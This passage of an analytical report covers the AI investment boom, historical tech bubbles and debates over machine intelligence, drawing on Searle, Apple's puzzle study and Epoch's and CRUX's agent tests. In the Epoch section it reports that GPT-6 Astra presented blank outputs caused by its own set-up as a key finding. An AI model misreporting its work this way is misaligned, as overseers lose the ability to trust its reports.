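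*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) also reports that just over half of the managers surveyed expected at least one big cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Some 38 per cent chose those companies' bonds as the most likely starting point for a credit crisis. Yet only 3 per cent predicted a recession, and managers as a group still held more technology shares than their benchmarks called for, even after reducing their positions.

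Chinese AI shares fell before American ones. By late October the STAR 50, an index of Shanghai-listed technology companies, had dropped about 40 per cent from its mid-year peak. Sterling, citing Reuters, puts the loss at roughly $480 billion. In the United States, Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October, after its search advertising grew more slowly than investors had expected, and AI shares in general fell sharply in November. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) took this as a sign that investors had begun to heed the warnings, though he was less confident that AI was a bubble than he had been about housing twenty years earlier.

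Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) has a panel of experts assess the field every five years. In a November report, which Constantin summarises, the panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". Investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms, but the panel could not find AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. It calculated that Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 per cent of the rise in American share prices in 2025.

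### Revenue, and a loss of $80 billion

The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and what it said about companies' returns may already be. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales rose from about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer, according to the investor Nathan Benaich's annual report, as summarised in PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026). These combined figures are run rates, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, so they overstate what the companies collected.

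Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same half-year, but most of it arose because investors decided that the company was worth more. Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion on such notes and its share price then rises until the promised shares are worth $5 billion. Its accountants record a loss of $4 billion because it now owes something worth $5 billion, although no cash has left the company.

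The operating loss, which excludes the change in the notes' value, was $693 million. Anthropic's preferred figure is an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, which leaves out charitable gifts and the shares it gives its staff. Paying staff in shares is a cost to the other shareholders, so the operating loss is the fairer figure. Even so, the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

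The filing also provides evidence about circular financing. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents in sales for every dollar it spent on computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's sales in the second quarter of 2026 at $11.6 billion and its computing costs at $5.6 billion. At that level, Anthropic can pay its suppliers out of sales and does not need to recycle their investments. Nearly half of its revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the buyers there are mostly other businesses.

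The weak point in Anthropic's finances is its future costs. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts, and Anthropic must pay 70 per cent of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter sales were $16.8 billion, and at that rate $441 billion equals more than six years of sales.

Growth could shrink that burden, but it has slowed. Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the second quarter, then rose by 45 per cent in the third. Landymore reports that many business customers have begun to limit their spending or use cheaper Chinese models for some work. Before the public filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. That is five to seven times the company's third-quarter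 rate, and the November share offering valued it even higher, at about $1.5 trillion.

The AI100 verdict therefore fits the investment as a whole better than it fits Anthropic's current business. Optimists expect sales to catch up with the spending. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, doubts that money will be what stops AI. RealClearPolitics' *The AI Boom Is Not a Bubble* (2026) lists a December article by the economist Nouriel Roubini, who thinks people have "vastly exaggerated" the risk.

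### What $740 billion of equipment has to earn

A simple calculation shows how much growth the optimists need. Suppose companies buy $740 billion of equipment that lasts five years. It loses $148 billion in value each year (depreciation), and investors who want a return of 10 per cent need another $74 billion a year. The equipment must therefore bring in about $222 billion a year, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. In general, equipment that costs *C* and lasts *L* years must earn *C*/*L* + *rC* a year above its running costs to give investors a return of *r*.

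| Equipment lasts | Depreciation per year | 10% return | Needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $247bn | $74bn | $321bn |
| 4 years | $185bn | $74bn | $259bn |
| 5 years | $148bn | $74bn | $222bn |
| 6 years | $123bn | $74bn | $197bn |
| 10 years | $74bn | $74bn | $148bn |

If the chips become obsolete after three years instead of six, the same purchase has to earn over 60 per cent more each year. Nobody knows which lifetime is right, because it depends on how quickly better chips arrive and whether old ones remain useful. The formula slightly overstates the earnings needed, because it charges a full return on equipment that has already lost part of its value. Equal yearly payments that returned the money with 10 per cent on the outstanding balance would be about $195 billion a year over five years, or $298 billion a year over three.

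Some of the money buys assets that last longer than chips, which lowers the requirement. Sterling reports that about three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending in the September quarter went on short-lived equipment such as processors. If that share held for all $740 billion, and the remaining quarter lasted twenty years, the requirement under the first formula would fall from $222 billion to about $194 billion. Delays raise the requirement, because a chip that waits a year for electricity may have only four years left to earn back its cost. Amazon expected to hold about $5 billion of Nvidia equipment before final deployment, under a programme it describes as best practice.

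OpenAI and Anthropic have sales of $105 billion a year, less than half of the required $222 billion. This comparison overstates the gap because cloud companies also use the equipment for advertising and for thousands of other customers, but it also understates the gap because OpenAI and Anthropic have to pay their own staff and can't pass all their sales on to the owners of the chips. One more doubling would bring their sales close to the required amount. However, the $740 billion covers only one year of spending. If companies spent as much every year for five years, the equipment in use would have to earn about $1.1 trillion annually. Someone who expects AI sales to keep doubling for three or four years can reasonably call the spending sensible, but someone who expects growth to level off soon should call it a bubble.

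### Railways, dot-coms and Lisp machines

Sharma cites a 2018 study which found that the most revolutionary innovations of the past two centuries all produced major bubbles. If so, a bubble is hardly evidence that a technology is unimportant. It isn't good evidence of importance either, because there have also been bubbles in things like tulips.

British railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845. By 1850 they had fallen by about two thirds from their peak, and many of the lines that Parliament had authorised were never built. Yet between 1843 and 1850 the network grew from about 2,000 miles to more than 6,000, and trains kept running after the investors had lost their money. Britain's mania was also a poor guide to which country would gain most militarily, since Prussia's army made the best use of railways.

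The dot-com crash followed a similar pattern. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78 per cent. Telecommunications companies had laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and several went bankrupt. But people kept using the internet, and the companies that came to dominate it, including Amazon and Google, were mostly American. The internet became very important to national power despite the crash.

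AI's crash in the late 1980s is the best precedent for the sceptics. Businesses had bought expert systems, programs that applied thousands of rules written by hand from interviews with specialists. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers built for Lisp, the language most AI researchers used. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. A deeper fault was that the programs failed on cases their rules did not cover, and each new rule made them harder to maintain.

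Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to take the lead in intelligent computers, and the Pentagon responded the next year with its Strategic Computing programme. Neither produced the machines its founders had hoped for or altered the balance of power between the two countries. Some useful work survived, including an AI scheduling program that American planners used to move troops and supplies for the Gulf War.

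After the crashes, passengers still wanted trains and households still wanted the internet, but few firms wanted more hand-written rules. Today's AI looks more like the railways in this respect, because customers are spending rapidly growing amounts on it. That evidence would weaken if sales fell once sellers had to charge enough to cover the $222 billion.

### If prices crash

A crash would show that investors expect less profit than they did before, but their reasons would matter more than the size of the fall. Sharma expects the boom to end when the bond market pushes long-term interest rates so high that companies can no longer afford to borrow. Such a crash would reveal almost nothing about what AI can do, since higher rates also ruin builders of good houses. If prices fell because customers found that the systems made too many mistakes and cancelled their contracts, the crash would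 be evidence about capability, as it was for expert systems.

Profits can also disappoint because a technology is cheap and everyone has it. Benaich's report finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. At that pace, the same work costs over 90 per cent less after a year, and much of the benefit goes to users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they pay for it. The boom can therefore be a bubble even if AI is important. The economist Jared Bernstein, in a conversation published as Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), calls it "probably a bubble" and says in the same answer that AI may prove "transformational" for productivity.

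Existing models would keep working after a crash, and a buyer could run a bankrupt company's model the day after the sale. New models would come more slowly, because each one needs money for chips and experiments. This slowdown is how a crash would bear on the strong claim about state power. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that rivals can match a frontier model within months, a one-year halt in American construction could erase the American lead. China spends much less on AI, according to Sharma, and its government supports its models, so a loss of private money might slow it less.

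An AI crash could also harm the United States through its public finances. In 2025 Sharma called AI a "magic fix" that investors expected to solve many of the country's other problems (reported in Ma, *AI is becoming the ‘magic fix’ as America places ‘one big bet’*, 2025). *Why the bursting of the AI bubble*, an article in The Globe and Mail, argues that a crash would make foreigners sell American government debt faster and raise the cost of borrowing. The central bank could not cut interest rates sharply without weakening the dollar's position as a reserve currency. This is a worst case, and investors have often bought American debt for safety in past crises. But a state that pays more to borrow has less to spend on its armed forces, however capable its AI laboratories are.

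Other countries would suffer too. South Korea's stock market grew from $1.5 trillion at the start of 2025 to over $5 trillion in the summer of 2026, and chip exports pushed Taiwan's growth close to 10 per cent in some quarters. India and most of Europe missed the boom, so they have less to lose directly.

After a crash, cheap equipment might help a technology spread. According to Ding's theory, the advantage goes to countries with many competent engineers, and those engineers could rent computing for very little while owners were desperate for customers. The railway and fibre booms left infrastructure that was useful for decades. Chips would be useful for less time, because they become obsolete in five years, possibly before the economy recovers. Buildings and grid connections would last longer.

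Governments would probably intervene if a crash threatened a leading AI laboratory. When the fibre company Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, a Hong Kong conglomerate tried to buy into its worldwide network but withdrew after American officials raised security objections. A Singaporean company took control after accepting conditions on how it ran the network. Officials would presumably guard a failing AI laboratory at least as closely, and might also lend it money, buy its services for the armed forces or take it over. A crash could then leave the state with more control over AI than it had during the boom. It would also give the companies their strongest motive yet for telling governments that AI decides which states are powerful.

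## The view that machines are not really intelligent

People who say that AI is not really intelligent may mean any of three things. Some mean that a machine understands nothing, however well it performs. Others mean that machines rely on shortcuts that fail on problems unlike those in their training. Still others mean that machines cannot do open-ended work, such as research or design, where there is no quick, agreed way to check whether the result is good. Testing these objections requires different evidence. A machine that did everything perfectly would disprove the claims about shortcuts and open-ended work, but not the claim about understanding.

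### Performance without understanding

The American philosopher John Searle gave the classic argument for this view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who could not read Chinese, imagined working alone in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and an English rulebook. Someone outside passes in a question written in Chinese. Searle matches its characters by shape to those in the rulebook, copies out the reply the rules prescribe and passes it back. The replies are so good that people outside believe he is fluent. Searle has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he cannot tell what the questions were about. He concluded that running a program is not enough by itself to produce understanding.

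Searle accepted that machines could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He also accepted that something else with the brain's causal powers might understand.

Many philosophers answer Searle with the systems reply, which holds that the whole system of man, rulebook and characters understands Chinese, and that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer. Similarly, no single brain cell understands Chinese, although a Chinese speaker's brain is made of them. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. This did not persuade his critics, since a man who ran such a program in his head might have a second mind whose thoughts he was not aware of.

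Neither side can settle this by experiment, because Searle stipulated that the answers are perfect. Alan Turing had already addressed a version of the problem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that the only way to be sure a machine felt anything would be to be that machine, and that the same is true of other people. In practice, people politely assume that others think. That assumption may be safer for people, who have brains like one's own, than for computers, but nobody can work out from this difference what computers will fail to do.

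*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, contains an argument that looks similar but does include a prediction. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

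Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and what people intend by them, which usually concerns the world outside language. They argue that a system trained only on the expressions cannot learn the intentions. When they gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, its replies were fluent but would not have saved the sender.

Today's frontier models give sensible advice about bears. This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it may seem, because the models have read a great deal about bears, while the octopus had read only small talk. Developers also now train models on images and on the results of running the programs the models write, as well as on text. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems that learn from form alone, so their argument describes current models less well than it described GPT-2.

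Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the idea its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They described a language model as a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper covers other dangers, including the energy used in training and the prejudices in text that nobody has checked. They also warn that readers of fluent text supply the meaning themselves, and there is good evidence for this. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist mostly by turning the user's statements into questions, and was alarmed to find that people credited it with understanding. Fluency is therefore only weak evidence that a machine understands, though it doesn't count against understanding either.

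In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) argue that the greatest human achievements need four things besides language: invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness. Of these, chatbots now lack only a body and, apparently, self-awareness. Lacking a body has practical consequences, since a chatbot cannot repair a tank, but it is much less clear whether lacking self-awareness has any.

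### Success by shortcut

A system uses a shortcut when it gets the right answer from a clue that tends to accompany that answer. Epic's sepsis software, for example, used records of what doctors were already doing. A shortcut fails when the clue disappears, and an opponent can remove the clue on purpose.

Go programs had been far better than any human player for years when, in 2023, a strong amateur named Kellin Pelrine beat one of the best, KataGo, in 14 of 15 games. He used a weakness that researchers had found by training another program to search for one. KataGo failed to detect a large loop of stones closing slowly around its own, a danger a human player would easily have spotted. Researchers later tried three ways of repairing such programs, but newly trained attacking programs defeated all three.

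In June 2025 a team at Apple looked for a similar weakness in reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of working before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time: the Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, river crossing and stacking blocks. A program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

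The team compared reasoning models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with versions that answered without the long working. The plain versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, but the extra working helped on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the exact method for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

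Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote partly as a joke and with Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author. The reply contained mistakes, but several of its points were sound. The Apple team had asked for every move, and models sometimes stopped because the list was getting too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, models wrote it correctly. The Apple team had also marked models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three people.

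A small chance of error on each move also becomes a large chance of failure over a long solution. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *m* moves right with probability *p*ᵐ.

| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right | 99.99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | practically 0% | 0.03% | 44% |

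A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves will usually solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven discs, which takes at least 127 moves, and almost never solve it with 13, which takes at least 8,191. So a collapse in accuracy does not necessarily mean that the model has met a kind of problem it cannot reason about.

These points do not explain all of Apple's results. The team allowed 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. At about ten tokens a move, that is enough to list the moves for 12 discs, but accuracy collapsed with fewer discs than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, but failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. The Apple team suspected that the model had seen few such crossings in training. This is their best evidence for shortcuts, because length cannot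 explain why the model failed the shorter puzzle.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone had already given a general account of such disputes in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who knows arithmetic still makes mistakes when tired. Firestone argued that fair comparisons put people and machines under similar constraints. For example, researchers had fooled image-recognition programs with changes to a picture that no person would notice. Human eyes are too coarse to register those changes, so the result doesn't show that people see more intelligently. Likewise, few people could write out 1,023 moves without a slip, and nobody would conclude from their mistakes that they cannot reason.

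Defenders of machines can abuse the distinction between competence and performance by excusing any failure as a lapse in performance, and critics can abuse it by dismissing any success as performance without competence. Testers can avoid this by naming the constraint that supposedly caused the failure, removing it and testing again, as Lawsen did when he asked for a program.

Another way to detect shortcuts is to set problems too new to have been in the training data. The ARC tests do this with unfamiliar visual puzzles, and the research group Epoch AI has tried it with a video game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so the training data contained a lot about it, and the researchers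 therefore also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the sequel's hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 35 per cent of runs, while top human players win about 95 per cent. Some of the models' skill clearly carries over to newer material, though a sequel is not very different from the original game.

### Open-ended work

Most office work has no result as clear as winning a game, so Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help. It also got about the same background information as a new employee would.

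Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements on average. Epoch would need a score of 100 to hand a task over. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing, although its own set-up had caused them.

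Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmarks. Either the benchmarks don't measure office work well, or they do and even the best models are not yet good enough at it.

Epoch's tests cover a few tasks at one small organisation, whose staff also set the standard. The October score is also hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues warn that a model that meets 65 per cent of the requirements is not 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, because the missing requirements may be the hardest. A human employee's first draft might not meet them all either, and employees usually get comments and a second try.

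Research is the open-ended work that matters most for power, because AI that does AI research could make a short lead decisive. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, part of a project called CRUX. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so that the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model that analyses tables is getting data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and rented chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

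Human experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing servers and produced complete manuscripts, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. Their judgement was much weaker. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, inconclusive experiments. An automated reviewer found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with more than half their money unspent and with papers that exceeded the conference's page limit.

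The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and had answered the same questions differently themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor are among the study's authors, and the result suits their view of AI as normal technology. However, Kirgis and colleagues collected predictions in advance, published the reviews and repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. A more serious weakness is that no human worked under the same limits. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and few people could write a publishable paper in six days. The study is therefore good evidence that these agents could not replace a strong research team, but not that they were less intelligent than most people.

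In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a more objective test, in which Epoch asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time and achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains. Agents do better on long, messy projects when they can tell whether they have succeeded. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes CRUX's first experiment, in which an agent developed a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent needed human help once, when it lost track of where it had stored some credentials.

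Turing responded to claims that nobody will ever make a machine do X, which he called "arguments from various disabilities". His examples of X included being kind, showing initiative and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people reached such conclusions by induction. They had seen many machines, all built for narrow purposes, and assumed that every possible machine must have the same limits. He also suspected that a machine that did X would not impress the objectors once they learned how mechanical its method was.

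This is a good reply to anyone who infers from Epoch's tests that machines will never do such work, but it does not address the Epoch and CRUX researchers' narrower claim that machines cannot do it yet. Enthusiasts cannot safely extrapolate either, because fast progress on tasks with checkable answers, including proofs of famous theorems, does not guarantee equally fast progress on tasks without such answers.

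### Whether human-level intelligence has already arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026 that machines have already achieved general intelligence. They think critics ask too much of it. In their view, a general intelligence need not be perfect or master every subject, since no person meets either standard. It also need not work like a human mind or be superintelligent. People judge one another's intelligence by what they do, and the four think the same evidence should count for machines.

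Some of their evidence comes from Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time after five-minute conversations, compared with 23 per cent for ELIZA. But the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, and without detailed instructions its score fell to 36 per cent. Passing for human in a short chat also requires few of the abilities that Epoch and CRUX tested.

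In reply to the comment, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argued that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. They use Firestone's distinction against machines, to argue that a system can reproduce the answers intelligent people give without the competence behind them. Their argument is persuasive only if the lack of competence leads to failures somewhere, as with KataGo and the loop of stones. Otherwise it reduces to Searle's claim about understanding.

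Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed scoring AI on ten broad abilities that psychologists measure in people. By their count OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 57 per cent of AGI, with no points for storing new long-term memories. The scholars in *Nature* would not treat such a gap as disqualifying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". A jagged system outdoes experts at some tasks and fails at others that look easier.

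States already employ millions of people of ordinary intelligence, so a machine adds to their power when it provides a rare ability, or a common one in huge quantities at low cost. It can provide either long before it matches people at everything, which is why neither an average score nor the label "AGI" is much use for judging power.

### From intelligence to state power

Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, applied the objection to government policy in 2023, arguing that AI "is not actually intelligent" and that governments are wrong to treat it as if it were. National strategies liken AI to electricity, and one proposed requiring other state-funded investments to include AI. Poor countries could lose the most, by spending money they need for farming, sanitation or clean energy on unproven AI.

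Most of the reasons Chatham House gives are about performance. It cites language models' unpredictable errors, the meagre gains from medical AI and the absence of self-driving cars at scale. These were sensible grounds for caution at the time, but the one about cars no longer holds. By the end of 2025 the American company Waymo was selling hundreds of thousands of driverless taxi rides a week. Chatham House had allowed for such progress, calling it undeniable that AI would someday succeed in areas where it was struggling. It also argues that no AI system can be accountable in the way a person can. That argument is about what machines are, so no improvement in their performance would refute it.

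Chatham House also recommends giving AI's failures more weight than its successes. That is reasonable for a government deciding whether to use software to look for welfare fraud, because no gain in efficiency can make up for the harm of a false accusation. But it is bad advice for judging a rival's strength. A general who discounted what an enemy's AI does well because it does other things badly would underestimate the enemy.

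The claim that machines lack understanding does not by itself support any conclusion about power. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who understands no Chinese gives perfect answers in Chinese by following rules. If a program that understood as little as he did located a submarine, the crew would be in just as much danger. Anyone who expects the lack of understanding to cause mistakes has to say which mistakes, and then look for them. Lindsay argues that computers cannot command because they do not "give a damn". He may be right, but his argument needs evidence that systems with no cares of their own make worse decisions in war.

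Beliefs about whether machines understand can still affect power. If officers, voters or allies refuse to let a machine choose targets because they think it understands nothing, their state will adopt some weapons more slowly than a rival without that objection, whether or not they are right.

Shortcuts matter more in war than in business, because enemies try to confuse software and customers seldom do. KataGo's defeat suggests that drones could be fooled if they recognise targets by features that an enemy could discover and disguise. A single flaw of this kind might cancel a large lead in average performance, which would help the weaker side.

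If AI agents are weak at open-ended work, that would limit the strong claim about state power, which depends on AI speeding up research. If engineering takes a fraction *f* of researchers' time, and agents do it *s* times as fast while people do the rest at their old pace, research as a whole goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if engineering takes 80 per cent of the time and agents do it ten times as fast, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if agents did the engineering instantly, research would go at most five times as fast, or twice as fast if engineering took only half the time. A six-month lead would then equal at most two and a half years of ordinary progress in the first case and one year in the second, compared with five years if all research went ten times as fast. That is still a considerable advantage, and some sources of power hardly need open-ended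 judgement. Finding faults in an enemy's software, for example, has a clear test of success.

These limits may not last. The Remote Labor Index measures how many freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, AI agents complete well enough for a paying client. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to that standard when the test came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8 per cent, helped by better supporting software. Epoch has dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Agents still fail most of the freelance projects, so the objection still holds for now. But Anthropic took only months to replace the model that failed the CRUX study. A navy expects to use a new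 ship for about thirty years, so its planners also have to consider what later models might do.

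## The charge that critics change their standards as machines improve

Enthusiasts often accuse people who deny that machines are intelligent of moving the goalposts. They say critics name something a machine can't do and, when a machine does it, name something else without conceding that the first standard was met. Pothos and Widdows note that a flawless conversation, or a translation between languages, would have been an unquestioned sign of intelligence until computers could manage them. MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, an essay on computer chess, calls the "caviling" about the machines' success "pathetic".

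The charge matters to the argument about world power because governments have to decide whose warnings to believe, and a critic who never admits a mistake deserves less attention. Anyone can check the charge, because it concerns what particular people said. It holds only if the same person held both the old standard and the new one. The old standard must also have been firm, ideally a barrier task, meaning something the critic said in advance that machines could not do without real intelligence. Finally, machines must have met that standard without the critic acknowledging it.

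Most accusations of moving goalposts are weak on whether the critic firmly committed to the original standard. A critic who says "a machine that can't play chess isn't intelligent" has not said that a machine that can play chess is intelligent, so the critic has nothing to retract when a computer becomes world champion.

### The AI effect

The complaint is much older than chatbots. Pamela McCorduck, author of the AI history *Machines Who Think*, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking. She also described an "odd paradox": other fields absorbed AI's successes, which left AI researchers with only the problems they hadn't solved. The computer scientist Larry Tesler's slogan, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", was printed by Douglas Hofstadter in 1979. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks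 told *Wired* magazine that once researchers understand a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it just computation. The AI effect is now the name for this tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

Tesler later said that people had misquoted him, and that he had actually said *intelligence* is whatever machines haven't done yet. The two versions describe different habits. Software that reads printed text or transcribes speech used to be AI research, and engineers stopped calling it AI when it became reliable. They changed the label without having to abandon a standard. Researchers sometimes dropped the label when funders had lost faith in the field. Today, by contrast, sellers attach it to almost anything.

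Tesler's own version of the AI effect is about what people think intelligence is. Brooks offers an innocent reason for the effect, which is that a trick looks less clever once someone explains it. Turing's reply to the "disabilities" arguments shows that he expected the same reaction. The AI effect becomes moving the goalposts only when someone had said beforehand that the task required intelligence.

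Chess has the longest record of such claims. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that he had been wrong a year earlier, when he told his AI students that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. He also noticed "a lot of people rushing to assure us" that Deep Blue wasn't really intelligent. He didn't name them, so we can't tell whether any of them had ever offered chess as a test.

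### Dreyfus: a famous prediction he never made

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was his generation's most prominent critic of AI. According to the popular story, he said that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess, and then lost to a computer himself.

Dreyfus did lose a chess game in 1967 to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), an MIT memo, has sections headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" and "Nor Can Dreyfus". The joke is fair, but it makes the game rather less significant. A chess coach who went through the moves in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) thought that Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, was a beginner.

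Dreyfus did not make the prediction about chess that is attributed to him. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, traced it to a sentence about one game in Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. Dreyfus reported that a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and journalists later turned this into a claim about all computers for ever. Dreyfus was attacking Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. At the end of 1965, Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess".

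The day after Deep Blue's victory, Dreyfus and the philosopher Daniel Dennett appeared on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. Dennett said that now was the time for sceptics "to start moving the goal posts". Dreyfus answered that he had always called chess a formal game, which a computer could in principle play at championship level.

This is accurate but incomplete. The 1965 paper does say that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, but it also lists chess among "uncomputable games". There are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many to search, so a program has to select which moves to examine. To do that, it needs definitions of concepts such as danger. But whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced checkmate is coming, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A person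 makes the concept as precise as the move requires, but Dreyfus thought that a program would either use a crude definition and play badly, or get stuck in a circular one.

Deep Blue overcame this partly by searching on a scale impossible in 1965, and partly by a method Dreyfus had not considered. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a move a bonus if strong players had chosen it in the same position and done well. This let it use expert judgement that no expert had written down as rules.

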